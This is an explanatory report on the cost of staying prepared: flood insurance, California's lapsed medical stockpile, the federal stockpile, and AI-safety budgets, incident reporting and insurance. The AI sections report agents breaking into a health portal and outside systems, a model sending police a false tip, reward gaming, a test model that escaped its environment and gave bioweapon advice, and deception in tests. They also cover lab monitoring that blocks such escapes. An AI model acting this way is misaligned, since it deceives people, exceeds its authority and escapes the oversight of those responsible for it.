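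Higher prices do lead fewer people to buy or keep insurance. In October 2021 the government began to charge new customers for flood insurance according to the risk of each property, and it raised prices for existing customers more gradually from April 2022. *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake* (Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky, 2025) compared areas with large price increases to areas with almost none. By October 2024 new policies had fallen by 11% to 39% and existing ones by 5% to 13%, with the largest falls where prices were due to rise most. In the poorest quarter of areas, new policies fell by as much as 60%.

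Some of those customers may have gone to private insurers. The federal programme lost 224,000 home policies between December 2021 and December 2023, while private insurers gained 75,000. After an earlier price increase, about a third of the owners who didn't renew had sold their homes. Gourevitch and colleagues found that demand usually fell by a smaller percentage than prices rose, and they conclude that price alone can't explain why so few people have flood insurance. In 2019, only 48% of households in the high-risk areas had it.

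## What happens to public emergency stockpiles in quiet years?

Public stockpiles tend to grow quickly after a scare and then decay, because governments buy the supplies once and find the upkeep easy to cut. California spent more than $200 million on masks, ventilators and mobile hospitals after a bird flu scare in 2006, stopped paying to maintain them in 2011, and was left with expired masks when Covid arrived. The federal government gave out 85 million masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace them. A government that stops maintaining a stockpile loses the supplies it has already bought as well as future protection, whereas CalPERS gave up only future payouts when it dropped its hedge, and a household that lets its flood policy lapse can buy another.

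### What California bought

In 2006, health officials feared that H5N1, a strain of bird flu, would start to spread between people, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger asked the legislature for $400 million to prepare. The California Department of Finance's *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006) argued that this strain might not cause a pandemic, but the same equipment would be useful in other disasters, which were certain to come.

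The legislature's budget adviser, Elizabeth Hill, recommended cutting the plan by a third, according to California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal*. The state eventually spent a little over $200 million. It bought a third of the ventilators in the plan, but one more hospital than the plan called for.

| Item | Plan in May 2006 | What the state bought | What it had in March 2020 |
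|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile hospitals, 200 beds each | 2 for $12 million | 3 for $18.3 million | Parts of all three |
| Ventilators | 7,183 for about $100 million | 2,400 | 514, in boxes unopened since 2011 |
| N95 masks, which filter out airborne viruses | $50 million worth | 50 million | 21 million, past their expiry date |
| Kits for extra hospital beds | Number not fixed | 21,000 beds | Scattered among local agencies |

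Each of the three mobile hospitals was a set of tents that could fill a car park, with a surgery ward, intensive care and X-ray equipment. Upkeep paid for fresh supplies and for workers who could set up a hospital in less than three days, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*, which also gives the hospitals' price.

Schwarzenegger had presented the $400 million as one-time spending, but the equipment also had yearly costs. Keeping the hospitals ready cost about $1.7 million a year, or 9% of their purchase price. California Healthline's *State Mulls Donating, Selling Reserve Medical Equipment* reported in 2011 that storing and maintaining the whole collection, which the state valued at $166 million, cost $5.8 million a year.

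### How the upkeep ended

Jerry Brown became governor in January 2011, during a budget crisis. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Final Action Report* describes a $27.1 billion gap, which the legislature closed partly with $15 billion of spending cuts. The $5.8 million was about 0.02% of that gap.

The hospitals' upkeep was a large expense for the small agency that looked after them. The California Department of Finance's *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011) lists it at $1.727 million, more than half of the roughly $3 million a year the agency got from the state's main fund for its own operations. If the agency had to give up some of that money, it had little to cut besides the hospitals and its staff. A later edition of the same budget paper puts the agency's money from the main fund at $1.2 million in both 2011–12 and 2012–13.

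When Brown first proposed the cut, lawmakers considered giving the equipment away or auctioning it on eBay, but hardly anyone argued that it was useless. In June 2011, after members of both parties had agreed to the cut, the Democratic assemblywoman Bonnie Lowenthal pleaded in the Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* for one more year of upkeep. She said that three-quarters of California's hospitals stood in earthquake zones, and warned that without maintenance the mobile hospitals would be "as good as useless", because testing the instruments and replacing the medicines would take too long in an emergency.

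The state then spent two years looking for a cheaper way to keep the hospitals. By February 2012 officials were considering letting the manufacturer lease out two of the three in return for waiving its $1 million annual fee. They also considered smaller warehouses, a set-up time of five to seven days instead of three, and shipping the hospitals to Haiti. In March 2013 the agency's director, Howard Backer, told a Senate hearing that it had been "scraping together funds" and couldn't continue past June, the Idyllwild Town Crier reported. To save money, the agency had moved the only mobile hospital in Southern California to the north. It had just received permission to use a federal grant to keep the equipment, with one hospital ready to deploy quickly and the other two to follow.

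Most of these cuts kept the equipment but made it less ready to use. Such cuts are tempting in a quiet year because a stored hospital that takes a week to set up looks the same as one that takes three days.

The state did not restore the funding after the budget crisis passed. State revenue grew 36% between 2011 and 2014, according to a Hoover Institution article very critical of Brown, though the article's dollar figures imply nearly 50%. A co-author of a bill to spend $2 million on the hospitals' upkeep recalled in CalMatters' *California needs to make critical investments now in emergency preparedness* that it passed the Assembly and then stalled. Restoring the programme would have required a new appropriation, in competition with every other claim on the money, whereas before 2011 the funding continued as long as nobody objected.

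### What was left when Covid came

In March 2020, reporters from the Los Angeles Times and the investigative newsroom Reveal found the old budget papers and reported the programme's history. CalMatters quotes their list of what the programme once held, which includes the 50 million masks and the 2,400 ventilators. One of the reporters, Lance Williams, said in the Center for Public Integrity's *Lance Williams details California's loss of COVID-19 medical supplies* that the state had given the ventilators away and that his team had tried to trace them. Neither Brown nor the administration of his successor, Gavin Newsom, would defend the 2011 decision on the record.

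California had donated most of its emergency supplies to local hospitals, which did not maintain them, according to CalMatters (2020). All 21 million masks still in the state's emergency stock had expired. Governor Gavin Newsom said that several hundred of the state's 514 ventilators didn't work, and a fuel-cell company in San Jose was repairing them.

But some of the stock was left. The state handed out the 21 million old masks, and KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu* reports that only some of them had expired. Hospitals also used parts of the three mobile hospitals, as an official explains in ASPR TRACIE's *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California*, a federal collection of lessons from the pandemic. Some hospitals put up three to six tents, which at times nearly doubled their emergency department space.

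### Was the upkeep worth paying?

Suppose that in an emergency the collection was worth only $166 million, the state's valuation. Then spending $5.8 million a year on upkeep was worthwhile if the annual chance of an emergency was above 3.5%, or one every 29 years. Pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, about once every 25 years. The 2009 pandemic was so mild that California never needed its hospitals, but the state also has earthquakes, so the upkeep roughly broke even on this basis.

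But the $5.8 million covered only storage and maintenance, and an N95 mask typically lasts about five years on the shelf. If the 50 million masks cost $50 million, as originally planned, replacing them every five years would have added $10 million a year, for an annual total of $15.8 million. That raises the break-even hazard to 9.5%, or one emergency every ten or eleven years. Even if Brown had kept the upkeep in the budget, most of the original masks would have expired long before 2020, so somebody would also have had to pay for new ones.

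Whether the stockpile is worth its cost depends on how much more the equipment is worth in an emergency than it cost to buy. If it is worth three times as much, the break-even hazard falls back to about 3.2%, even with the replacements. Three times is probably too low for masks in the spring of 2020, when hospitals were rationing them and couldn't buy more at the old price. Under California's current guideline, 75 million masks are a 90-day supply. By that measure, the original 50 million would have lasted 60 days, and the 21 million that remained would have lasted 25.

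The case for the mobile hospitals is weaker. The state later acquired five more from the federal government, and they got little use during the pandemic. California could reasonably have sold the hospitals and kept buying masks, but the budget papers and hearings were mostly about the hospitals, which were more visible.

### The Strategic National Stockpile

The federal government set up its own emergency store of medicines, vaccines and equipment, the Strategic National Stockpile, in 1999. It gave out 85 million N95 masks from the stockpile during the 2009 pandemic. In early 2020, the stockpile held about 12 to 13 million.

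Replacing the masks would have been cheap. At California's price of about $1 each, 85 million masks would have cost $85 million, about 14% of one year's budget of roughly $600 million. Spread over a five-year life, that is $17 million a year, or less than 3% of the budget.

But 85 million masks would have lasted about nine days in a severe pandemic, based on a March 2020 estimate by federal health officials that the country could need 3.5 billion in a year. Keeping a full year's supply fresh would have cost $700 million a year, more than everything else in the stockpile combined, so officials would have had to give up other supplies to pay for it.

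US officials mostly spent the emergency stockpile's money on protection against biological attack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has documented how much of the money went to anthrax and smallpox. In 2021 The New York Times reported that anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's budget through most of the previous decade.

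Greg Burel, who directed the stockpile for most of those years, has defended these priorities. Hospitals and builders buy N95 masks every day, so factories make them whether or not the government orders any. Governments are almost the only buyers of anthrax vaccine, so the factory may close if they stop ordering it. This is a good reason to spend more on vaccine in normal times, but it fails in a pandemic, when everyone needs masks at once. Many of the mask factories were in China, and in 2020 countries around the world were bidding for what they made.

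The way Congress paid for new drugs further strained the stockpile's budget. A separate fund, Project BioShield, bought the first supplies of new treatments for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Once a regulator approved a treatment, the stockpile usually had to replace expired doses from its own budget. Each approval therefore added a permanent expense to a budget that grew little. No similar fund paid for masks.

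It is hard to say whether officials got the balance between masks and vaccines wrong. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and nobody has caught smallpox since the 1970s, but a large attack with either could kill a great many. A fair comparison would need the yearly probability of such an attack, which is about as uncertain as that of an AI catastrophe, and the quiet years after 2001 could not settle it. But spending 3% of the budget on masks would have left nearly all of the vaccine programme intact.

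### What has happened since Covid

Both stockpiles grew greatly. By January 2022 the federal one held more than 700 million N95 masks, and the White House gave 400 million to the public. Congress also raised the federal stockpile's regular budget, which reached about $980 million in 2024. But the GAO reported in 2022 that the stockpile had often held less than the recommended quantities of medicines and vaccines between 2015 and 2021, which officials blamed on a lack of money.

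Before the pandemic, California's emergency supplies barely covered two basketball courts. At their peak they filled 52 football fields, and by late 2024 they were down to about twelve and a half. KFF Health News reported that the state still had 101 million masks, 88 million of them N95s, which was 26 million more than its guideline called for. The state had also begun sending out more than 2 million items of protective equipment from the stockpile to protect up to 10,000 farmworkers from a new outbreak of bird flu in dairy herds, before anyone in California was known to have caught the virus.

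The stockpile budget was already shrinking. In 2023 the state cut its funding for protective equipment by a third after deciding it needed no more purchases for Covid. In 2024 it dropped plans for eight large trailers to move supplies between warehouses, and it was cutting nearly $40 million, almost a quarter, from a $175 million stockpile budget over four years. But lawmakers rejected most of a proposed $300 million cut to public health.

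These cuts are milder than those of 2011. A state with more masks than it thinks it needs can sensibly stop buying them for a while, and a 2020 law also requires hospitals to keep their own three-month supply. The harder decision is whether to replace the masks when they expire. Those bought in 2020 and 2021 expire after five years, in 2025 and 2026. Replacing 75 million masks every five years at $1 each would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times the upkeep funding that California cut in 2011.

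### Do voters reward preparedness?

Budget officials answer to politicians, and politicians answer to voters, so the neglect may start with what voters reward. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They matched each county's results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the damage from natural disasters there and with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness. They then compared each county with itself across elections, which removes lasting differences between places, such as Florida having more hurricanes than Ohio.

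Where relief spending rose, the president's party gained votes. Where preparedness spending rose, it gained nothing they could detect.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness spending by checking whether counties that received more of it suffered less damage later, and found that $1 saved about $15 in future damage. If that is right, voters were rewarding a much worse use of their money, and politicians had good reason to go along with them.

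The $15 figure is an estimate from observational data, and other estimates are lower. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that federal disaster-prevention grants save about $6 per dollar spent. Floods and storms also hit the same counties every few years, so preparing for them saves money quickly. A stockpile of masks for a pandemic would probably save less per dollar on average. Preparedness spending may have won no votes simply because voters seldom knew about it.

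Sean Gailmard and John Patty offered a different explanation in *Preventing Prevention* (2019), using a mathematical model in which rational voters still don't reward prevention. In the model, the politician knows whether a threat is serious but voters don't, and some politicians would spend the money for their own benefit even when the threat isn't serious. Everybody can see that relief is needed after a flood, but when the government buys equipment beforehand, voters can't tell whether it is responding to a real danger or doing a supplier a favour.

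An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a threat serious enough to justify a stockpile appears in 5% of years. Nine politicians in ten buy only in those years, and the tenth buys every year to please a supplier. In an average year, 4.5% of politicians buy in response to a threat (90% × 5%) and 10% buy for the supplier. A voter who sees a purchase and knows nothing else should conclude there is a 69% chance it was for the supplier (10 ÷ 14.5). Rewarding every purchase would therefore be a mistake, and a voter who doesn't do so isn't being short-sighted.

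California's purchase fits this picture quite well. In 2006 the state planned to skip part of its usual competitive bidding, its own budget adviser thought the plan was a third too large, and no bird flu pandemic came. By 2011 a sceptical voter had some reason to think the $200 million was wasted. Brown won re-election easily in 2014 and left office in January 2019, 14 months before the state needed the masks.

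The two explanations can both be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If voters don't notice preparedness, publicity might be enough. If they can't tell good spending from bad, publicity won't help without a judgement about the threat from somebody with nothing to gain from the purchase.

Neither explanation requires voters to dislike prevention, and research at Georgia Tech in 2026 found support for it. California nearly tested that support at the ballot box. After Covid, a group called Californians Against Pandemics gathered more than a million signatures for a ballot measure to tax incomes above $5 million and fund pandemic prevention. The campaign collapsed after one of its main backers, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud. The organisers withdrew the measure before the election in exchange for the state adding pandemic technology to the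 aims of an existing medical research programme. In November 2024 a spokesman for the state's health agency said it was unclear whether that programme would get any more money.

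## What does it cost to stay prepared for AI disasters today?

Nobody publishes a total, but the parts with public budgets cost very little. The United States spends $10 million a year on its government centre for testing AI models, less than California would need to spend to replace 75 million masks as they expire. Britain spends about eight times as much on its testing body. The larger costs are AI companies' internal spending, general defences such as disease surveillance, and the sales a company loses when it holds back a model.

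### Government testing bodies

A government testing body looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, such as finding security flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. It can warn officials before a model reaches the public. Britain, the United States and the EU run the best-known such bodies, and only the EU's can force a company to make changes.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the department, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025 as part of a multi-year budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the US centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British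 institute's yearly budget. That implies about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million, which fits £240 million spread over four years.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October. If that covers the same four years, the yearly budget will rise by half, to about £90 million. The institute also supports a funding consortium giving up to £27 million to research on making AI systems follow human goals, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a parliamentary answer from the minister for AI.

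Testing may also get more expensive. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester who gives a model little computing power may underestimate what it could do in a cyberattack with more. If testing costs rise, a flat budget would buy weaker evidence each year.

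The US centre is much smaller. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress sought more money for the centre, reports that it received $10 million of the $55 million Congress gave its parent agency for AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million and shows that the administration requested $28 million for 2027. The same request would cut the parent agency's budget by 28%, not counting projects that Congress picks itself. In June a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

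The centre may have bigger problems than money, and they don't show in its budget. ABC News reports that one director lasted only days in April and the next resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. This worried critics who want the centre's judgements to stay independent, though others thought the arrangement might bring it more money.

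According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and changes from their makers, and impose penalties. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models only since 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). If each employee costs €120,000 a year, which is a guess, its staff cost about €17 million a year.

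That is probably too few people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted well over 100 responsibilities when the office had about 125 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. The Commission added staff as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

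More money for testing would still leave large gaps in knowledge. In November the British institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Finding out that something has gone wrong

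Governments can respond to an AI incident only if somebody tells them about it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

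This showed a clear lack of readiness. Three months is a very long time if an agent is still inside a system or has copied itself elsewhere. The harm was small because of what the agent did, and no defence that depends on a warning could have limited the harm.

Anthropic was also slow to notice a problem. In July 2026 it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The earliest break-in dated from April, but the company found the incidents only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. It began the review because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. Later that summer, Philadelphia police learned that a tip they had received two months earlier about an unsolved murder was false and had come from a Claude model, according to The Business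 Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

A delay like this can include the time before a company notices what its model has done, which calls for better monitoring, and weeks when the company knows but says nothing, which call for a legal deadline.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it mostly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their makers. A break-in at a health portal might not count, and neither law requires a company to notify the Australian government.

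A reporting system can justify its cost in ordinary years because small incidents happen often. An emergency plan, which sets out who decides, whom they call and what they may shut down, goes unused in those years, so the only way to find its flaws is to rehearse it. Carpenter and colleagues cite exercises at the research organisation RAND in which players tried to handle an AI system that had escaped control. RAND concluded that governments have no shared framework for responding.

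Disaster rehearsals can be kept up for years. The US Treasury has run 11 yearly terrorism exercises for insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers have taken part. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated loss was more than $240 billion. A similar exercise for AI disasters might need more money, since an AI disaster could spread through many countries and industries at once, but it could involve many of the same insurers and methods.

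### Switching off a model

The power to withdraw an AI model costs almost nothing until somebody uses it, when the cost is large. The US government used this power in June 2026.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days. Anthropic said the order meant it had to disable both models for all its customers, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). A member of the House of Lords said in a debate that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

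A government can get a dangerous model off the market within days, and perhaps within hours. The Commerce Department did so without a new law by using its existing control over exports, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which also reports that the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The ban was a crude method, though. Anthropic had opened Mythos 5 to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many of them were using it to find their own weaknesses before attackers did. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, writing that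 it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

They may have been right about this case, but a regulator that waits for certainty will act too late in others. To reduce the harm from a false alarm, officials could decide in advance which hospitals, power companies and security teams keep access when everyone else loses it, and companies could build the controls to do this. The order also had a less visible drawback. A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that AI companies might stop volunteering their models for government tests if a disputed result could take a product off the market.

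Withdrawal also works only for models that run on their maker's computers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

### Safety work inside the laboratories

AI companies do much of the daily work of preparedness themselves. Their safety teams test models, look for signs of deception, watch what agents do inside the company and stop them if necessary. OpenAI has built tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026).

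Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar tool, which blocks a model's attempts to probe or escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the July incidents, the company relied mainly on setting up each test environment correctly. In those incidents, a contractor's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and there was no second barrier. The company now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and to watch the model throughout.

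The cost of this work is hard to measure from outside. Anthropic's account leaves out the two most useful figures, the number of people who work on safety and their share of computing power. Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April, and that each team had to meet strict conditions before returning. Most had done so by early summer. If an engineer costs the company $500,000 a year and the average transfer lasted three months, their time cost about $19 million. That is nearly twice the US testing centre's yearly budget, and it doesn't include the researchers who also moved.

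### General defences

Many defences against an AI disaster would be just as useful against an ordinary one. A hospital needs much the same defences whether a virus came from a laboratory, a market or a terrorist using an AI model. The same is true for a power company, whether a person or an AI found the flaw in its software.

In October, Britain's Treasury announced £295 million of new money for biosecurity, cyber defence and critical infrastructure, compared with £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI. Biosecurity will receive £165 million, of which £100 million will set up a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats and £65 million will improve disease surveillance and develop medical countermeasures. Another £60 million will go to AI-based cyber defence, and £70 million to a centre that will find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

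The US administration proposed cutting $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2027, and the agency already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. The White House said the cut would return the agency to its core mission. The proposed cut is about 40 times the $17 million increase requested for the AI testing centre, so a country could spend more on AI safety and still be worse prepared for an AI-assisted cyberattack.

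Cyber defences are in constant use. The Straits Times reports that in late November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the government's work and pensions department. Disease surveillance is also useful every year, unlike stored masks and medicines.

| Part | Latest figure | One-off or yearly | Use in a year without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
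| UK AI Security Institute | About £60 million a year, plus £120 million in new money; over 100 technical staff | Yearly, but the new money is a total | Tests new models |
| US testing centre | $10 million a year; $28 million requested for 2027 | Yearly | Tests new models, but has stopped publishing results |
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, over 40 on safety; budget – | Yearly | Enforces the AI Act |
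| Incident reporting | – | Yearly | Handles small incidents |
| Emergency plans | –; the US terrorism exercise costs $4 million to $7 million | Yearly | Rehearsal only |
| Power to withdraw a model | – | Mostly paid when used | None |
| Laboratories' safety teams and compute | – | Yearly | Test and monitor models |
| Anthropic's security drive | About 150 engineers for a few months | One-off | Fixes weaknesses |
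| UK cyber defence package | £130 million in total | Not divided by year | Finds and repairs flaws |
| UK biosecurity package | £165 million in total | Not divided by year | Surveillance is useful; countermeasures wait for an outbreak |
| US emergency stockpile | About $980 million in 2024 | Yearly | Almost none |

(A dash means that the accounts cited above give no figure. The stockpile covers all emergencies, and AI is a small part of the reason for having it.)

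Together, the three government testing bodies cost around $110 million a year, on the estimates above. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, proposed spending up to A$100 million a year on Australia's institute alone. That would be about 0.014% of the federal budget, but far more per person than Britain spends on its own institute.

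A large initial budget may not cover later running costs. California paid 9% of the purchase price of its mobile hospitals each year to keep them ready. At that rate, Britain's new £100 million biosecurity laboratory would need £9 million a year after its initial funding runs out, and probably more, because most of a laboratory's spending is on staff. The laboratory will also depend on up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies might not renew.

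### Delay as a premium

The premium for holding back a model is lost sales, and perhaps a smaller lead over a rival. Companies held back models repeatedly in 2026.

| When | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic threw away part of a training run after the model began to game its rewards | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to the practice tasks on which its models train | About a month |
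| From April | Anthropic's product teams stopped work on most new features | Until the teams met their security conditions, mostly by early summer |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks and some security tests | Several weeks, longer for some tasks |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| October | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations | No end date announced in October |

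OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers and users intend. The tests found more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The next model came out two to seven weeks after Astra's planned launch, depending on when in October that would have been.

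The lost sales from a delay could be large. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of AI services a year and loses 2% of its sales during a six-week delay. That is about $115 million, or more than 11 years of the US testing centre's budget. The 2% is an assumption for illustration, and the true figure might be close to zero if customers wait, or much higher if they switch to a rival and stay there.

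Anthropic suspended internet access in October after its models were found to have targeted government websites, among others. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) does not report what the suspension cost. It probably makes testing slower and less realistic, since an agent that can't reach the internet can't show how it would behave there. A safety measure can therefore reduce what the company learns about safety.

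The benefits of a delay are rarely visible, but an Anthropic experiment gives some idea of them. During the April freeze, the company's staff flagged more than 10% of the practice tasks for problems, including tasks that rewarded cheating. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks. In simulations, that model escaped its test environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

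That supports Anthropic's view that cleaning up the tasks prevented worse incidents. It doesn't prove that the freeze was necessary, because the company chose tasks it already knew to be bad, and ordinary checks might have caught many of them. The work also didn't address the source of the July incidents, which happened in evaluations run by outside organisations. Anthropic admits that it had neglected evaluations, especially external ones.

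Unlike CalPERS's hedge, a delay does not appear as an expense in the accounts. The pressure to end it comes from competitors instead. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic distinguishes a company that puts safety ahead of its own speed from an industry that agrees to slow down together. It said in August that the world would benefit from having a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together as soon as possible.

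### Commitments the laboratories gave up

One of the best-known promises of resources for AI safety did not last. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the 20%. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

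The promise also covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of whatever it had later. If the company's total tripled, the team's share would fall below 7% even if OpenAI kept its word. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power the team received, so outsiders learned that the company was falling short only when people inside spoke to reporters.

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic made a different kind of promise, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause alone. It argued in the revised policy that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as security against the most capable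 state hackers, without government help. In place of the old commitment, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

The argument about rivals is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so dropping it because of competition removes it in the situation it was meant for. On the other hand, a promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false comfort, and admitting that openly is better than quietly breaking the promise.

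Critics have taken the decision as evidence that the company's safety claims are hollow. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week.

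Anthropic's freeze in April and its pauses after July all came after it had dropped the promise, so it was still willing to delay some work. But these pauses lasted days or weeks and covered parts of its work, while the promise could have stopped the training of a whole model until the safeguards were ready. Managers also now have to decide on each new pause separately and weigh it against the competition.

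## Can insurers or investors carry the risk of an AI catastrophe?

Insurers and investors could carry part of the risk, probably for disasters that cost up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Only a government could pay for anything larger. So far, insurers and investors carry very little. The largest policy from a specialist AI insurer pays up to $50 million, many ordinary insurers are getting permission to exclude AI from their policies, and by June 2026 nobody had sold investors a bond that covers an AI disaster.

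### What insurers cover now

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. If a firm's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, its general liability policy may pay because nothing in it excludes AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and they charge nothing extra for it. Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard wording for US insurers introduced clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 insurers have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. The insurer W. R. Berkley's wording bars any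 claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm could lose its cover because somebody suing it mentioned AI. But insurers don't always use their approved exclusions. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to apply its own.

A few insurers sell cover written for AI. Since 2018 Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million if the customer's AI agents pass a safety certification with tests every quarter. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

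*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers said eight of the products covered hallucination (a model confidently stating something false). None covered the combined losses of many firms that rely on the same failed model. The comparison rests mostly on insurers' public statements, so the cover in their contracts is probably narrower.

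### Why a shared fault is hard to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year and will get more than 130 in only one or two years in a thousand. It can therefore promise $10 billion of cover with about $130 million in hand.

Now suppose all the firms use the same AI model and lose the money only if that model fails, which also has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but if the model fails, the full $10 billion is due at once. If the investors who supply that $10 billion want 5% a year for putting it at risk, their return adds $500 million to the yearly cost. Each firm then pays about $60,000 a year for cover, compared with little more than $10,000 when the losses were independent.

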